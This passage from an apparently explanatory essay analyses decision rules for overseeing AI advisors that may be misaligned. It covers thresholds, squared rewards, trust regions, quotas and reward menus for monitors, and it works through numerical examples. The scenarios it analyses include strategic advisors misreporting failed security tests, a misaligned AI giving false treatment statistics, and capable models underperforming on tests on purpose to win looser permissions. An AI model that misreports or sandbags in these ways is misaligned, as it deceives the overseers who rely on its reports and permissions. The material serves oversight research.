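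The developer can restore the incentive by keeping a separate record for each advisor, so that the judge learns how often that advisor's reported passes are right. The squared rule then gives 82.5% accuracy for any value of s. Separate records also help a judge with a fixed threshold. That judge is right 90% of the time with honest advisors and 70% with strategic ones, so its average accuracy is 90% minus 20 points times s. The squared rule is therefore more accurate when s is above 37.5%.

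The table compares the two arrangements under the assumption that the strategic advisors in the mixed pool are copies of one model and share a policy the judge knows.

| Strategic share (s) | Mixed pool, fixed at 50% | Mixed pool, squared rule | Separate records, fixed at 50% | Separate records, squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 82.5% | 90% | 82.5% |
| 12.5% | 82.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
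| 20% | 78% | 73% | 86% | 82.5% |
| 33% | 70% | 72% | 83% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 70% | 82.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

In the mixed pool, the squared rule becomes better at about 31%. If nothing holds the strategic advisors to a policy, they report a pass every time, and the squared rule is never better.

A higher fixed threshold can beat both judges if the developer knows roughly how good the evidence is. With a threshold of 70%, the judge still accepts every honest pass, since those programs are 79% likely to be secure. Strategic advisors who want to stay credible can misreport only about 7% of all failures, so the judge is right at least 85% of the time, even if every advisor is strategic. But this judge would reject everything if the test were only 80% accurate, or if more than 7% of the advisors in a mixed pool reported a pass every time.

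### Other base rates and unequal losses

The break-even share depends on the base rate. The table uses the same test and equal losses. The fourth column assumes separate records, and the last column shows how many hidden strategic advisors it takes to make a mixed pool's advice worthless to a judge with a fixed threshold.

| Base rate (p) | Fixed at 50%, strategic advisor | Squared rule | Squared rule is better above | Mixed pool is worthless at |
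|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 85% | s = 53% | s = 14% |
| 30% | 70% | 82.5% | s = 38% | s = 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 82% | s = 20% | s = 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | s = 31% | s = 100% |

Adopting the squared rule is most urgent at a base rate of 50%, where a strategic advisor does the most damage to a judge with a fixed threshold. At a base rate of 20%, a pass is only 69% likely to be secure even when the advisor is honest, so a few false reports are enough to make passes useless.

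Suppose that accepting a flawed program is twice as bad as rejecting a secure one, which raises the judge's threshold to 67%. If a wrong rejection counts as a loss of 1, the judge loses 17 per hundred programs with an honest advisor, 30 with a strategic one, and 22 under the squared rule. With separate records, the break-even share of strategic advisors is 39%, almost the same as before. In the mixed pool, however, the strategic share that makes the advice worthless falls from 33% to 11%. If wrong acceptances are three times as bad, that share falls to 3%.

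The squared rule rejects many good programs, so it becomes less attractive when wrong rejections are the more serious mistake. If a wrong rejection is four times as bad as a wrong acceptance, the squared rule is better only when at least 73% of advisors are strategic.

### Advisors with unknown aims

These calculations assume that a dishonest advisor wants programs to be accepted. One that wanted to cause harm might also report good programs as failures. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) makes no assumption about what a misaligned advisor wants. In its model, the advisor reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. Dworczak and Smolin look for the decision rule that does best in the worst case.

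For a judge that either accepts or rejects and has no evidence of its own, they prove that the best rule is almost always to trust every report or none. Let G be the average gain from accepting the claims the judge should accept, and L the average loss it would suffer by accepting the others. The judge should trust the adviser if the probability that it is honest is above

max(L, G)/(L + G).

With the 90% accurate test and a base rate of 30%, accepting cases that pass gains 20 points of accuracy, and accepting those that fail loses 60. The judge should therefore trust the adviser only if it is at least 75% likely to be honest. If wrong acceptances are twice as bad as wrong rejections, the threshold rises to 90%.

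Randomizing the threshold can't improve this guarantee, because it influences only advisors that respond to the reward.

If the judge has evidence of its own, it can trust the adviser in part. Dworczak and Smolin's example is a doctor who combines her own assessment of a patient with an AI's reading of an X-ray to decide whether to order more tests. She takes the AI's probability at face value inside a *trust region* and replaces anything more extreme with the nearest end of that region. When the two mistakes are equally bad, their formula gives these regions:

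| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even if the doctor is 90% confident that the AI is honest, she should treat a report of 95% as if it were 76%. This is because honest advisers rarely hold extreme beliefs, while a liar would often send extreme reports if the doctor acted on them. If missing a sick patient becomes more serious, she should trust high reports more and low ones less.

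Unlike a sceptical judge, the doctor has no reason to abandon her rule once she hears the report, because the rule is already her best response to the most harmful strategy a misaligned AI could use.

For a true-or-false claim, an advisor that is less than 50% likely to be honest is useless in the worst case. When a question has more possible answers, advice can be useful at a lower chance of honesty. Suppose one of ten components contains a flaw, each is equally likely to contain it, and the advisor knows which one does. If the advisor is 20% likely to be honest, the component it names contains the flaw at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. A liar can't cancel this out, because it has to spread its false answers over nine components. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states, advice can be worth using when the chance of honesty is only slightly above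 1/N. A developer who doubts an advisor might therefore do better to ask where a flaw is most likely to be than whether one exists.

### Limiting what the AI can decide

If the chance of misalignment is too hard to estimate, a developer can instead decide how much damage to risk. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) begins with an example that shows why checking the AI against known statistics isn't enough. A treatment is known to help 40% of patients, and a new measurement divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The treatment actually helps everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one, but a misaligned AI reports that it helps two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. That report is consistent with the known 40%, so the doctors treat the larger group and help no one.

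Fudenberg and Liang (2026) later changed the model so that the designer fixes how many people in each group receive treatment and the AI chooses who they are. In the running example, the judge might let the AI choose 30 of every 100 programs to accept. If the AI is aligned and has perfect information, all the rulings are correct. If it is misaligned, it chooses 30 flawed programs and only 40% of the rulings are correct. Rejecting every program would make 70% of the rulings correct, so letting the AI choose could raise or lower accuracy by 30 points. Letting it choose only 10 programs reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss to 10 points.

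The two always change together at this rate if the AI's information could reveal anything. The designer can then choose only how much weight to give the worst case. The best limit is zero if that weight is more than half, and 30 if it is less. In the 2025 version, one interpretation of the weight is the probability that the AI is misaligned. The designer then still needs an estimate of s, but only to choose among the options, not to identify them.

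Restricting the AI's information can improve the tradeoff between the best and worst cases. Suppose both cases get equal weight and 30% of programs are secure. Under Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, the best choice is information that can prove a program secure but can never lower its chance of being secure below 16%. The AI should choose about 16 programs in every hundred. Accuracy is 86% in the best case and 59% in the worst, a possible gain of 16 points against a loss of 11. Evidence that proves a program flawed is more dangerous here, because a misaligned AI could use it to find and accept the worst programs. The designer should give the AI unrestricted information if the worst case has less than 35% of the weight, and none if it has more than about 71%.

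In practice, a developer may not know how conclusive a set of inputs could be. Fudenberg and Liang assume the designer can choose these limits freely, and leave deriving them from real data to future work.

Their hospital example also shows where to start relying on the AI. Treatment helps 52% of one age group, 70% of another and 10% of a third. As the hospital becomes less worried about the worst case, it should rely on the AI for the 52% group first, then the 70% group, then the 10% group. This order holds even though a strategic advisor gains most from claims near the threshold. The hospital has little to lose in the first group because its default treatment is right barely half the time, and the limits on the AI cap the damage.

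### A weak monitor and a menu of rewards

Another possibility is to change the AI's incentives without first learning its preferences. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies rewards for AI agents with unknown preferences and abilities. In one example, a strong AI, the actor, knows the truth and chooses an action. A weaker AI, the monitor, doesn't know the truth but can see how the actor is biased, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor may also be biased.

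The human could let the monitor approve or block the actor, set a range of permitted actions, or set the actor's reward. More power lets the monitor correct the actor more precisely, but towards the monitor's own goal, so, as with the squared rule, it helps the human only when enough actors are biased. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, the human wants an action equal to it, and the loss is the square of the error. The monitor prefers actions 0.1 above the truth, and biased actors prefer actions 0.3 above it. By the paper's formulas, approval is best for the human if fewer than 9% of actors are biased, a permitted range is best from 9% to 12%, and setting the reward is best above 12%.

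The human can do better by offering the monitor a fixed menu of reward schedules, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias in the actor. If the monitor picks the schedule that matches the actor's bias, the actor does what the human wants. Each schedule also rewards two extreme actions, which tempt the actor only if the monitor picked the wrong schedule. The monitor would gain a little by shifting the actor towards the monitor's goal, but it would lose much more whenever the actor took an extreme action. It therefore picks the right schedule, and the human gets the ideal outcome without knowing either AI's bias.

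The proof needs several conditions:

- The human knows an upper limit on the monitor's bias.
- The monitor sees the actor's bias exactly.
- The actor knows the truth, and its bias shifts its preferred action by a fixed amount.
- All three parties' losses grow with the square of the distance from their preferred action.
- The actor weighs the designer's rewards against its own preferences in the way the model assumes.

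The third condition excludes the advisor in the running example, which wants every program accepted whether or not it is secure. The menu's rewards depend only on the action, so they would affect that advisor the same way for secure and flawed programs, and at best would make it indifferent. The squared reward avoids this problem because it depends on the evidence the advisor shows.

Testing the AI before deployment may not reveal its type either. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one. If more capable models are less biased, tests can separate the types completely, and the designer does as well as if it knew each model's type. If more capable models are more biased, they can deliberately do badly on the tests to get the permissions meant for weaker and safer models. The designer can then do no better than give every model the same permissions.

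### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the overseer must know or control | What it can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 50% | The base rate, and that few advisors are strategic | How good the evidence could be |
| Higher fixed threshold | The base rate and the quality of honest evidence | The strategic share, if each advisor has its own record |
| Squared rule | The base rate and a separate record for each advisor | The strategic share and the quality of the evidence |
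| Penalties for exposed claims | How often an opponent exposes false claims and wrongly discredits true ones | The base rate and the judge's prior |
| Trust region (Dworczak and Smolin) | The chance that the adviser is honest and the quality of its evidence | What a misaligned adviser wants |
| Quotas and restricted information (Fudenberg and Liang) | The base rate in each group, what the inputs could reveal, and a weight for the worst case | How the inputs relate to the truth |
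| Menu of rewards (Bergemann and colleagues) | A limit on the monitor's bias and the form of everyone's preferences | The size of either AI's bias |

### An order of choices

A developer could take the decisions in this order:

1. Let the judge choose the tests or see every result, if possible. This removes the advisor's chance to select evidence and costs nothing in accuracy if the advisor is honest.
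2. Audit a random sample of each class of claims to find the base rate, then work out how accurate the judge would be with no advice.
3. Keep a separate record for each advisor, and start a new one whenever the model changes.
4. Add penalties for exposed claims if the judge can check the exposures and they are rarely mistaken.
5. During training, reward the advisor with the square of the judge's posterior, but make real decisions with a fixed threshold.
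6. Raise that threshold to a level that honest evidence will reliably clear. If the quality of the evidence is unknown, estimate the largest plausible share of strategic advisors. With a base rate of 30% and a test like the one above, use the squared rule for real decisions too if that share is above about 38%.
7. If the advisor might want to cause harm and not just win acceptances, apply the stricter 75% test. An advisor that fails it should get a small quota or no influence at all.
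8. Write down the rule before deployment, including which reports will trigger more tests or a person's approval.
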